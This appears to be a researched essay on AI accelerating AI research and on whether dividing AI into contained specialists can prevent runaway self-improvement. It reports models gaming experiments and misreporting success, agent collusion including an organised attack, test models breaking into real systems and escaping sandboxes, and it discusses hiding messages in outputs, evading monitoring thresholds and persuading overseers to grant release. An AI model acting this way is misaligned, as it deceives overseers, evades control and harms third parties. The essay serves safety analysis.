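Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic also withheld the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration over the next year. The withheld analysis may be the most useful part of the missing evidence for task segmentation, because it would help show which steps it would be most effective for people to keep.

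If AI really has doubled the pace, it must be helping researchers by much more than a factor of two. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, explains why. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from the fact that models improve through both better software and more computing. If only the software side has sped up, it must have sped up by more than two, and she takes a range of two to three. If labour and computing for experiments matter equally to software progress, then

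rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × computing)

With the same computing power, doubling the rate takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra also allows for ideas getting harder to find, which brings the current figure to perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelve.

The calculation assumes that extra labour can make up for limited computing, an assumption that Whitfill and Wu could neither confirm nor rule out with their data. If it can't, labour alone could not have doubled the pace, however productive the researchers became. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain.

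In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe. METR also thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### Where the models fall short

METR also reports that AI working entirely by itself can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training. Tests of AI on whole research projects support this.

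Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training technique, giving each 3,000 hours of processor time, a strong existing method to beat and no internet access. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) compares the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15 per cent when Owen and Bye compared the methods after similar running times. Claude Fable 5's technique brought no real improvement.

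Both models reported their work as a success. They had repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would eventually produce a better score. Their notes show they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A company that uses such a model as its method proposer has to check everything it reports, which takes up some of the time the model saves.

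Newer models, whose training data probably included the human method, did better but still fell short of it. This suggests that part of the difficulty is carrying out an idea, not just having one. But the test covers a single invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year ago would have.

Kirgis and colleagues had a similar result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026). Their agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who wrote the questions rejected both results.

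The same contrast appears in METR's regular tests, which *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) extended to longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. The models did worse at designing new tests of AI. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. However, they rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago.

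These failures are compatible with a doubled pace at Anthropic, because Epoch AI tested models that had to do a whole project alone, while METR studied a company where people choose the ideas and AI does most of the work that follows.

How much the failures matter depends on where progress comes from. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart, and that most progress in between consists of scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, a model that can't come up with new ideas can still speed up research a great deal. Someone who thinks progress depends on a few good ideas will give Epoch AI's result more weight. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) found this kind of disagreement at a workshop it held in July 2025. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that new data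 may not settle the disagreement, because experts start from different assumptions about how AI research works.

### Which parts of AI research look like ordinary work

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) lists several ways to improve AI without more hardware, including new architectures, training algorithms, better data, efficiency tweaks and the software that turns a model into an agent. Each involves coming up with ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging the results. The table groups the work by these activities because AI's share varies more between them than between the kinds of improvement. The ratings are rough and rest mainly on evidence from Anthropic, METR and Epoch AI.

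| Activity | Done by AI in late 2026 | Resembles ordinary software work? |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging code | Largely | Yes |
| Fixing the systems that run training jobs | Largely, under an engineer's direction | Yes |
| Making training code faster | Largely, once someone has set the checks | Yes |
| Running an experiment that someone has specified | Largely | Mostly |
| Reviewing code | Partly | Yes |
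| Searching for a method that raises a fixed score | Partly | Sometimes |
| Inventing a training method as good as the best human ones | No | No |
| Designing useful new tests of AI | Barely | No |
| Choosing problems and deciding which results to trust | No, though AI gives advice | No |

AI contributes most to the parts of AI development that look like ordinary software work. When an upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, Claude tested one setting after another until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while an engineer would have needed two or three days. A bank would want the same skill to fix a payment system that kept crashing. A company could forbid this use by keeping AI out of the systems where it trains its models, but not by banning tasks that look like AI research.

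The activities in the last three rows are easier to recognise, and people still do most of them. The *Technical primer* from Britain's AI Security Institute (November 2026) gives a similar account of the industry as a whole. It says that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. A rule that reserved these decisions for people would therefore change little today. But people make these decisions mainly because the models aren't good enough yet, and both Anthropic's test of research decisions and METR's ratings show that the models are improving.

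Anthropic reports that people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, so human review has become a bottleneck. The company now also has Claude check every proposed change. It estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chat service. That is a good reason to use the checks, but using them moves some of the work of checking AI from people to AI.

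### Many tasks, one model

Drexler's description of how AI would come to improve AI fits these facts well. AI has taken over one part of the work after another, and the gains have added up while people continued to direct the research. No system has redesigned itself entirely. Drexler's remark about bottlenecks fits too, since faster coding at Anthropic has mostly moved the delay to review and to choosing among more ideas than the company can pursue.

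Drexler's picture of separate specialists fits much less well. At Anthropic, the same family of general models writes the code, reviews it, runs the experiments and suggests what to try next. Agents can hand work to other agents, but those agents run on similar models, and one that fixes a training job could later help design a training method.

AlphaEvolve is closer to a service in Drexler's sense, because it accepts a defined problem and returns a program, but its language models are also general. Its predecessor, AlphaTensor, was built only to find ways of multiplying matrices, and for 4×4 matrices it improved on the known methods only in binary arithmetic. AlphaEvolve went further, using models that Google also uses for conversation and translation. It is narrow because of its evaluator, which a user can replace in an afternoon.

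If Anthropic wanted to keep AI from designing itself, it would have to control which tasks people and agents give to Claude and which of Anthropic's systems Claude can reach, because it has no separate system for proposing methods that it could shut down.

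## Whether divided parts add up to a general agent

A company that built separate specialists, and so could shut down its method proposer, would still want to connect them, because most specialists are of little use alone. Someone has to test a training method, or make a chip from a layout, before either has any value. Leibo and colleagues expect the most influential systems to come from joining separate abilities into fully autonomous agents, partly because of the pressure to reduce human oversight. Joined specialists might regain the breadth that the division was meant to remove, or only the capacity for self-improvement, which is enough for a runaway.

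### General intelligence as a patchwork

General intelligence might appear in a network of AI systems before any single system has it. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind call this possibility patchwork AGI. Their example is a financial report that four agents produce together and none could produce alone. An *orchestrator*, an agent that splits up a job and assigns the pieces, has one agent search for market news and company filings, a second extract revenue and income from the filings, and a third write and run code to find trends. The orchestrator then combines the results into a summary.

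The hypothesis requires agents with complementary skills, a common way for them to communicate, and a low cost of connecting them. Standards such as the Model Context Protocol already give agents a common way to communicate. The network will remain sparse if connecting agents stays expensive, but it could grow faster than anyone builds safeguards for it if the cost falls to almost nothing. Customers have a reason to use such networks because the best general model costs more than most jobs are worth.

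Patchwork AGI could develop gradually, or it could appear suddenly when someone introduces an orchestrator that makes much better use of existing agents. It might not need an orchestrator if agents can find one another in public listings and buy the skills they lack. Since nobody would have built it deliberately, people might not notice it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest tracking the hardest tasks that groups of agents can do but no member can do alone. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that constantly exchange information.

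When the patchwork hypothesis was proposed, most models could complete only software tasks that take a person less than three hours. The best models can now complete tasks that take a person a week, so a network has become less likely to reach general intelligence before a single model does. But the hypothesis still matters for task segmentation, because a law that limited every AI system to one domain would create the conditions for a patchwork. There would be many complementary specialist systems, and customers who would pay someone to connect them.

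### Where the breadth would come from

The orchestrator in the financial example has to understand the request, know which skills it calls for, and judge the results. Ngo raised this difficulty about Drexler's services, arguing that whatever combines them for unfamiliar tasks needs broad knowledge itself. If the orchestrator is a general model, the company hasn't really divided its AI. If it is an ordinary script, the group can do only the jobs whose steps a programmer foresaw. For example, a script that connects the searcher, the extractor and the analyst to produce financial reports can't organise a conference.

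Specialists joined by scripts therefore shouldn't add up to a general agent unless breadth emerges from their interaction. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* gives a reason to expect that it would, arguing that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new social units rather than better individual brains. Among primates, for example, intelligence increased with the size of the social group.

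Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has provided a large test of the idea. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) disguised their agents as ordinary members and had them post tasks to a population of more than two million. Some tasks were very hard exam questions, some required agents to combine information from several contributors, and some were as simple as counting in turn. The population did far worse on the exam questions than leading models did alone, and most posts in the simpler tests received no reply. Agents that did respond to scattered information often combined it correctly, so the problem was a lack of participation rather than understanding.

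*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found no durable structure on Moltbook either. Such structure is one of the signs Tomašev and colleagues would watch for. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) concludes that a group's intelligence depends on how its members are connected, and that huge numbers of members can't make up for poor connections.

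This is good evidence that having many narrow systems doesn't by itself produce breadth. It is much weaker evidence about a company that connects its systems on purpose, where each system has to work on whatever the previous one sends. Runaway self-improvement also doesn't require breadth. AI research repeats much the same cycle of proposing, training and testing, so a script may be all the company needs to connect its narrow systems.

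### How a script closes the loop

Assume that the method proposer writes each idea as a training program, along with a mathematical claim about why it should work. A plain scheduling script then repeats these steps:

1. It sends the claim to the theorem prover, and drops the idea if no proof comes back.
2. It sends the program to the training-code optimiser, which makes it faster.
3. It starts a training run with the faster program and tests the model that results.
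4. It sends the test score to the proposer, which takes it into account in the next idea.
5. If the new model is better at proposing methods than the current proposer, it installs the new model in the proposer's place.

This arrangement improves itself as a whole, even though no part of it redesigns itself. The proposer can't change its own weights, the prover and the optimiser have no information about what their work is for, and the script contains no AI. The improvement comes from the fifth step, which gives each new proposer the job of designing its successor. Without that step, the script would only run a search with a fixed proposer, which might find much better training methods but would leave the searching system unchanged. The chip-layout system adds a slower loop through hardware.

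Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves in general terms that harmless parts can form a harmful whole. The proof starts from a list of abilities and a set of rules about which combinations of abilities produce others. To find everything a group can do, one pools its members' abilities, applies every rule whose conditions the group meets, and repeats until nothing new appears. Suppose that one system has ability u₁, another has u₂, and there is a rule

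{u₁, u₂} → f

where f is forbidden. Neither system can reach f alone, but the pair can. Safety does carry over in the opposite direction. As *Runaway Reaction* (2026) explains, if everything a combined system can do is safe, then so is everything its parts can do.

The mathematics is simple, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have studied the same effect for decades. But the effect is common in practice. Of 900 recorded jobs from public tests of AI systems that use several software tools, 42.6 per cent included a step that needed two or more abilities at once. These jobs were not dangerous, but they show how often an inspector who examined each tool separately would miss what the tools can do together.

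By Spera's criterion, a group is unsafe exactly when its pooled abilities include a *minimal unsafe set*. This is a combination that leads to something forbidden, but no longer does so if any one ability is missing. For the company, one such set is

{propose methods, start training runs, install new models} → self-improvement

The proposer has the first ability and the script has the other two. The prover and the optimiser don't appear, because the loop can run without them, though less efficiently.

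If the company's list of rules omits a dangerous combination, the calculation will wrongly classify the group as safe. This example probably has at least one other minimal unsafe set. Given an evaluator that scored the trained models' performance instead of the code's speed, the optimiser could search for better training methods, much as AlphaEvolve searches for algorithms. It could then replace the proposer if the company shut the proposer down. Both sets include starting training runs and installing new models, so controlling those two steps protects the company even if it is wrong about which system can supply the ideas.

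### Which link to cut

The table shows what would happen if the company removed each connection in turn and left the others in place.

| Connection removed | Effect on the loop | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to the prover | Continues, with more bad ideas | Wasted training runs |
| Programs to the optimiser | Continues more slowly | More computing for each run |
| Programs to the training computers | Stops until a person starts the run | A delay before every experiment |
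| Scores to the proposer | Continues more slowly, since the script can still pick the best model | Ideas that don't build on earlier results |
| New models to the proposer's place | Becomes a search with a fixed proposer | A delay before each new generation |
| Chip layouts to the factory | Continues on existing chips | No better hardware from this source |

Only two of these cuts stop the self-improvement, and one delays the work far more than the other. Suppose each experiment takes two hours and builds on the one before. The script can run 84 in a week. If a person has to approve each one, and does so instantly but only between nine and five on weekdays, the company gets through 25. By contrast, if a new proposer is ready every thirteen weeks and people take a week to examine it, the review makes each generation take only about 8 per cent longer.

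The company would therefore do best to let the experiments run but have people install new models. Human review adds little delay while generations take months, but the same review would halve the pace if they took a week. A fixed proposer could also find a very large improvement within one generation, so reviewers would have to be willing to reject a model for being too much better than the last.

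Forbidding systems to modify themselves isn't enough to prevent runaway self-improvement. Holtman (2021) points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that an agent whose own core is protected may still build a more powerful sub-agent, so an intelligence explosion remains possible in the system as a whole. Holtman designed an interlock that stops an agent when the projected combined power of the agent and its sub-agents is too great. But if a sub-agent is already running by then, the interlock stops only the original agent. The sub-agent is unlikely to have its own interlock, because adding one wouldn't help the original agent reach its goal.

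For the same reason, the company's review has to cover every use of a new model in AI research, not just its use as the proposer. If an engineer asks the new model to improve the scheduling script, the model becomes part of the loop even if it was never installed as the proposer.

Tomašev and colleagues similarly propose dividing networks of agents into compartments. An agent that runs code, for instance, could reach an agent that supplies data only through a slow, monitored gateway. If one agent began creating others rapidly, automatic controls would isolate it and limit its computing power. In an emergency, operators could disable tools for self-modification. Their plan also includes safety standards for individual agents, constant monitoring, and legal liability and insurance.

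The group acknowledges that every channel that makes the network useful is also a way for something dangerous to get out, and that the agents could produce more requests than people can check. Agents might also learn to stay just below a known threshold, so the group would keep some thresholds secret. Many of the measures still need to be developed.

Even so, the group sees a real advantage in dividing AI, because people can regulate exchanges between systems more easily than the reasoning inside one system. In the company, an idea has to pass through the script several times before it can become a new proposer, and people can stop it at each handover. A general agent with access to the training computers could do all five steps by itself. The company could still take away that access, but it would have fewer places to intervene and less to inspect at each.

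### Whether the parts would collude

The loop doesn't require any system to deceive anyone. Collusion is a different danger, in which AI systems cooperate against the people who run them. For example, a checker might approve another system's bad work in return for similar treatment later.

Drexler thinks developers can readily prevent collusion. He considers it easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly, can see what the others do, and can succeed even if some refuse to join in. Developers can create the opposite conditions, often for unrelated reasons. They get better answers by having different systems compete to propose them, and they catch more errors by using critics with different training and opposing objectives. They can also start every job from the same saved state, so that no system retains a memory of earlier interactions, and give each system only the information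 its task requires.

As with Drexler's other safeguards, the benefit depends on independence. If ten critics each have a 20 per cent chance of exposing a deceptive answer, the chance that at least one does so is 89 per cent if they decide independently, but only 20 per cent if they all decide the same way. Drexler can therefore claim that adding untrustworthy parts may make the whole more trustworthy, provided the parts differ. In a later essay, *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he asks what would make collusion a losing strategy even for the most self-interested superintelligent AI.

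Bengio and colleagues are less confident. They argue that nobody has to program AI systems to collude, because cooperating at people's expense is rational whenever it helps the systems achieve their goals. AI systems may also cooperate better than people do, since they can communicate faster and may be able to examine one another's internal workings. Bengio and colleagues worry about self-preserving narrow agents with complementary skills. For example, an agent that can write persuasive messages and another that can break into computers could do together what neither could do alone.

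The disagreement depends largely on whether the systems have goals beyond their tasks. A theorem prover that only seeks proofs gains nothing by helping the layout system deceive the company, but two agents trying to avoid being replaced would have a reason to help each other. Drexler's competing critics are most useful against agents like these.

Drexler also describes a weaker form of common purpose. Useful services attract more resources, and competition leads to better technology, so an economy of services tends to expand and improve even if no part of it plans to. He calls such tendencies *tropisms* and insists they aren't evidence that the economy has a will, any more than an ecosystem has one. This is a fair reply to fears of services conspiring, but it is less reassuring about runaway self-improvement, which could come from the tendency alone.

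### Copies of one model

Most of the experimental evidence on collusion comes from language models, often from copies of the same model. Tan, Olhava and colleagues (2026), in *More than Independent*, gave copies of a model a four-question quiz and told each copy two of the answers. The answers were random numbers, so no copy could know the other two from its training. The copies could all write on a shared wiki, but it had no search function or list of pages, so a copy had to guess the exact title of another copy's page to read it. The instructions forbade sharing answers or using shared ones.

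The group counted how often a copy that lacked an answer found it on another copy's page and used it. Averaged over five models, this happened in 17 per cent of cases with two copies, 39 per cent with 16 and 56 per cent with 128. With 128 copies, the rate ranged from 13 to 93 per cent across the models. Copies of a model could find one another without arranging it beforehand because they tended to produce the same titles.

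These results need not contradict Drexler's view that large numbers make collusion harder, because the two situations differ. In the quiz, a copy needs only one accomplice who has posted the answer in the right place. In Drexler's scheme, a single honest critic can ruin the plan. More copies therefore help collusion when one accomplice is enough, and hinder it when everyone has to keep quiet, as long as the copies don't all make the same choice.

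The experiment supports Drexler on the value of differences between systems. When Tan and colleagues mixed copies of two models, the group colluded less than the average of the two models' separate rates, weighted by the number of copies of each, because the models favoured different titles. More capable models didn't necessarily collude more. Copies of Claude Opus 4.6 were able to coordinate, colluding in 55 per cent of cases without the rule against it, but they never colluded when the rule was in place.

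*Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The channel changed measures of collusion in both what the agents did and what they wrote, compared with agents that had no such channel.

Agents have also cooperated in this way outside experiments. Tan and colleagues recount that in July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated used an internal software registry as a message board and organised an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Earlier that year, other agents made about 17,000 edits to part of a German wiki, mainly to help one another with their tasks. Moltbook's members had little to gain from answering strangers, which may be why they cooperated much less.

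### What carries over to specialists

Companies now run hundreds or thousands of copies of one language model at once. Copies working as a team all have the same training and abilities, even when one plans, another writes code and a third reviews it. The team can work faster and keep track of more material than a single copy, but it gains few new kinds of ability because each copy was already general. Its successes are therefore poor evidence of how much narrow systems such as a theorem prover and a chip-layout system could do together.

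Evidence about collusion carries over better, but still only in part. The copies in the quiz could all read and write English, and they chose titles in similar ways. A prover trained from scratch on formal mathematics couldn't write a wiki page or guess the title another system had given one. The mixed groups suggest that differences between systems reduce collusion, but both models in them were general language models. Specialists adapted from one general model are an intermediate case, because they have different jobs but may keep enough of the original model's tendencies to find one another.

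The evidence about shared places to write probably applies to specialists too. In Drexler's engineering department, for example, the catalogue of earlier designs gives the design generators a shared memory. Its standard format leaves less room for hidden messages than a wiki does, but a complicated design has many details that hardly affect how it works, and a system could hide information in them.

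Making systems differ also has drawbacks. Tomašev and colleagues see an advantage in a network whose agents are copies of one model, because they are less likely to work at cross purposes. A company that wants independent checkers has to give up some of this advantage and pay to build or buy several models. Following all of Drexler's recommendations makes the company safer from collusion but not from the closed loop. Even if the proposer, the prover and the optimiser have different training, no memory and no information about one another, the script will still pass their results from one to the next.

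## Whether strict environments hold

In the company with four specialists, the script can install a new method proposer only because someone gave it access to the training computers. The other half of the proposal is to withhold this kind of access by putting each system inside an *environment boundary*.

### What a boundary can limit

A boundary can limit a system's information, memory, computing power, network access and form of output. Each limit hinders self-improvement in a different way, as the table shows for the theorem prover.

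| Limit on | What the prover gets | What it can't do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| Information coming in | Definitions, known theorems and the statement to prove | Study its own training code or research on AI |
| Memory between tasks | None | Pursue a long project a little at a time |
| Computing power | Eight chips for an hour | Train a successor |
| Network access | None | Fetch information, rent computers or copy itself elsewhere |
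| Form of the output | A formal proof or a report of failure | Deliver a training program, or advice to its owners |

The first two limits correspond to Drexler's knowledge metering and saved-state restarts. The third can leave a wide margin. Eight chips that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second would need nearly 400 years to train a model that takes 10²⁶ operations.

Most of these limits depend on restricting network access. A prover that can reach a shared server can leave notes there for its next task, and one that can reach the internet might rent more chips.

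The same limits would make the method proposer useless, because it has to read training code and experimental results and its output is a training program. It also works better if it remembers what it has already tried. The company can cut off its network access and limit its computing power, but the script will still run its programs on the training computers. A strict environment therefore works much better for calculation than for self-design.

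Companies already limit the form of a model's output for other reasons. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* describes letting users receive only specific results, such as a security alert or a patch for a vulnerability. This is meant to stop people from steering the model towards harmful uses, but it also limits what the model can communicate to people.

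### Chalmers's leakproof argument

In 2010 Chalmers considered a more elaborate boundary, a virtual world in which people could study AI systems before deciding whether to release them. In one version, the world has simple physics, and the systems' minds run outside it as separate programs. A system that examined its virtual body would find no brain to improve, and Chalmers expects it would probably come to believe that its mind was separate from its body, like a soul. It could still build computers inside the world and use them to design AI, but the speed of the simulation would limit the results.

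Chalmers calls the ideal a "leakproof singularity" and argues that it is impossible, or at least pointless. An AI system is useful only if it affects people. People must at least observe it, and once they do, information gets out and influences them.

The people who observe the system also decide whether it gets out. A system that can talk to them could describe the diseases it would cure and the lives it would save within days if they gave it more access. A superintelligent one could work out what would persuade them. It might not need to talk to them, because it could learn enough psychology from human writing to behave in whatever way would get it released. Chalmers therefore concludes that people would also have to keep information about themselves from reaching the system. Even then, it might learn something about them from quirks in the world they had designed.

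He thinks a superintelligence that wanted to leave such a world almost certainly would. He still recommends virtual worlds for earlier and weaker systems, because such worlds give people some time to observe the systems and are almost certainly safer than robot bodies.

The first part of this argument applies to anything useful, including a pocket calculator. The danger comes from the second part, which requires a system that has information about people, can send them a persuasive message and has some reason to leave. A theorem prover trained only on formal mathematics has no information about people, and a fixed output format makes it hard to send them messages.

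### When the answer is a proof or a drawing

A yes-or-no answer carries one bit of information, and a thousand of them carry about as much as one sentence of ordinary text. A formal proof can carry far more, because most theorems have many valid proofs and a system could hide a message in its choice among them. If 20 pairs of steps could each go in either order, the same proof would have about a million versions.

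The company can remove much of this freedom. A simple program could put the steps into a standard order. If a customer only needs to know that a theorem is true, another program could check the proof, delete it, and release only the verdict. The prover could still fail on purpose, but it couldn't pass off a false theorem as true unless the checker had a bug. Nobody would have to read anything the prover wrote, so it couldn't persuade anyone.

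A drawing of a part is harder to check than a proof. A simulator can confirm that a satellite bracket bears the specified loads, but the bracket might still crack at a temperature that nobody simulated. The drawing also affects the physical world once someone makes the part. Chalmers's argument is therefore stronger for drawings than for proofs, although a drawing is still a poor way to persuade an engineer to grant internet access.

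Neither format controls what people do with the results. A theorem about which training methods work fastest could help an AI company even if the prover had no information about what the theorem was for. The boundary keeps the prover from running a self-improvement loop by itself, but people can still use its proofs in a loop they run themselves.

### The undecidability theorem

A company might want proof that a system is harmless before switching it on, but *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) shows that no program can determine, for every possible system, whether it is harmless.

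The argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program will ever stop when it runs on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. Roughly, if such a program existed, someone could write a second program that uses the first to predict whether the second will stop, and then does the opposite.

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

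1. Suppose a program called Harm always gives a correct verdict on whether running a given program on a given input will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. T only calculates, in isolation from the outside world, so running it harms nobody.
3. Write a new program that runs T on I and then, if T stops, does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people exactly when T stops, so Harm's verdict on it also reveals whether T stops.
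5. This works for every T and I, so Harm would solve the halting problem. Since no program can do that, Harm can't exist.

For example, T could search for an even number greater than 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and stop if it finds one. To judge whether the new program is harmful, Harm would have to determine whether such a number exists, a famous question in number theory.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this result to superintelligence by assuming that a superintelligent machine can run any program and takes the state of the world as its input. Containing it perfectly would then require the impossible harm checker. At best, they say, people would have to accept some small rate of error. In *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, Haider concludes from this and related results that people should stop pursuing perfect control of self-improving superintelligence and work instead on detecting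 and correcting dangerous behaviour.

### Why a narrow system is not an arbitrary program

The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but people can still prove things about particular programs. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge, gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. Similarly, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. CSER adds that engineers could build an AI system that doesn't run arbitrary programs, though a complex system might still have unforeseen consequences.

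Alfonseca and colleagues anticipate this reply. They accept that engineers can verify restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. But they think a superintelligence can't be restricted in this way if people want its help with epidemics, poverty and climate change.

That assumption doesn't hold under task segmentation. A theorem prover doesn't need the state of the world as input or unlimited time to run. If its operators always switch it off after an hour, they know in advance that it will stop. If its memory is fixed, it has a finite number of possible states, so in principle someone could work out everything it might do.

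Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* that an ordinary neural network does a fixed amount of computation for each input. If the inputs have a fixed length, someone could test them all, but in practice this could take far too long. With inputs of only 100 bits, a computer that tested a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

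One proposal is to have a separate program check each output as the system produces it and replace any that fails with a harmless default. This works for any system that always stops, and nobody has to predict what the system will do. The difficult part is writing a program that can tell good outputs from bad ones.

For the theorem prover, that program is the proof checker, and the default is a report of failure. Nobody can write an equally reliable checker for business advice or a government policy. Narrowness helps containment because a narrow task can have a precise test for acceptable output. Containment in turn helps keep the prover narrow, because a contained prover can't pick up new knowledge or carry out a project that the test doesn't cover.

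Melo and colleagues warn that an outer loop can undo the guarantee. A language model that always stops after a fixed number of steps can become part of an agent that runs indefinitely, and a judge that approves each answer separately doesn't check what the agent does with the answers combined. They suggest a counter that eventually forces the whole agent to stop. The company's script is such an outer loop, so it needs its own limit.

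### Systems that change

A proof that a system is safe may no longer apply once the system changes. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) shows that even if engineers have verified the current version of a self-modifying system, no general procedure can determine in advance whether the next version will be safe. Turing proved that no general procedure can determine whether a program will stop, and Rice's theorem extends this result to almost any property of a program's behaviour. The paper applies the theorem to whether a system stays safe after its next change.

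So only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Gumbau Mezquita calls such systems narrow, which is an unusual use of the word. By this definition, a fixed version of a language model is narrow even though it can write both poems and contracts, while a Go program that retrains itself every night is not. The result therefore supports freezing systems between reviews more than it supports limiting each one to a single subject.

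Gumbau Mezquita also objects to Melo and colleagues' approach, arguing that a procedure can check any one finite system, given enough time, but no procedure can check every finite system that a self-modifying one might become. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to approve a system once and then let it develop. It doesn't affect the proof checker, which checks proofs correctly however much the prover has changed.

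Each way of containing a general agent has a drawback, according to Gumbau Mezquita. An agent that must prove each action safe can't take safe actions whose proofs are too long, and an agent that plans only a few steps ahead can't foresee distant consequences. An agent cut off from networks and machinery can't do most of what people want an agent for. These drawbacks hardly matter for a theorem prover, which takes no actions in the outside world and already has to prove everything it asserts.

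### Boundaries that failed in 2026

The best-documented failures of 2026 had a more ordinary cause, misconfigured test environments. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The models were told to retrieve secret information from a fictional target and that they had no internet access, but the connection had been left open by mistake. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and 15 systems installed it.

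Anthropic found that the models tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that they pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no sign that they had goals beyond those tasks. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. One incident happened in January, but the company didn't discover it until August, so a boundary can be open for a long time before anyone notices.

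The boundary failed here, but the AI hadn't been divided by task, since all the models were general agents. Division might not have helped, because the task was breaking into computers. A theorem prover with the same open connection would have lacked the skills to attack anyone, but a hacking specialist would have had the same dangerous skill as the general models and less general knowledge to help it recognise a real company. One of the general models did stop its attack when it identified its target as real, though it usually carried on when Anthropic reran parts of the test.

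In other cases, testers left the boundary open on purpose, or a system got through it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers had given it access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) notes that several OpenAI models had broken out of an isolated test environment. An outside tester also saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated that incident low severity.

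Newer models seem less likely to escape sandboxes. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.2 showed a lower tendency to do so in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

Making a model less inclined to escape doesn't strengthen its sandbox. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of exploiting each opening, the chance of at least one breach over a hundred independent openings is about 63 per cent. A company that leaves known openings in place is relying on the model not to use them, rather than on the sandbox to contain it.

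Mythos 5.2 could also do much of the specialists' work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the model they share formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. If the company used Mythos 5.2 as its theorem prover, the boundary would have to contain a system that is also an expert at finding software flaws. A prover trained only on formal mathematics would be much easier to contain, but none of the 2026 incidents involved a specialist like that. They also didn't involve a system trying to improve itself, so they are better evidence about how boundaries fail than about whether boundaries can stop runaway self-improvement.

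## Rules that keep AI out of AI research

A company can isolate its theorem prover and have people install every new method proposer, but this does little good if the company later drops these measures or a competitor never adopts them. Few rules yet keep AI out of AI research. By December 2026 Anthropic had announced limits on how its customers and its own researchers could use AI for AI research. Governments and campaigners had made proposals, but most gave little detail about what AI systems would have to stop doing.

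### Anthropic's limit on its customers

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it restricted the model's use for developing the most advanced language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 describes classifiers, programs that look for requests about this work, such as those involving pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or the design of AI chips. If a classifier detects such a request, the older and weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead.

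Anthropic says it worries that Fable 5 could speed up developers whose safeguards are worse than Anthropic's. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but the more willing a developer is to break those terms, the less effect they have.

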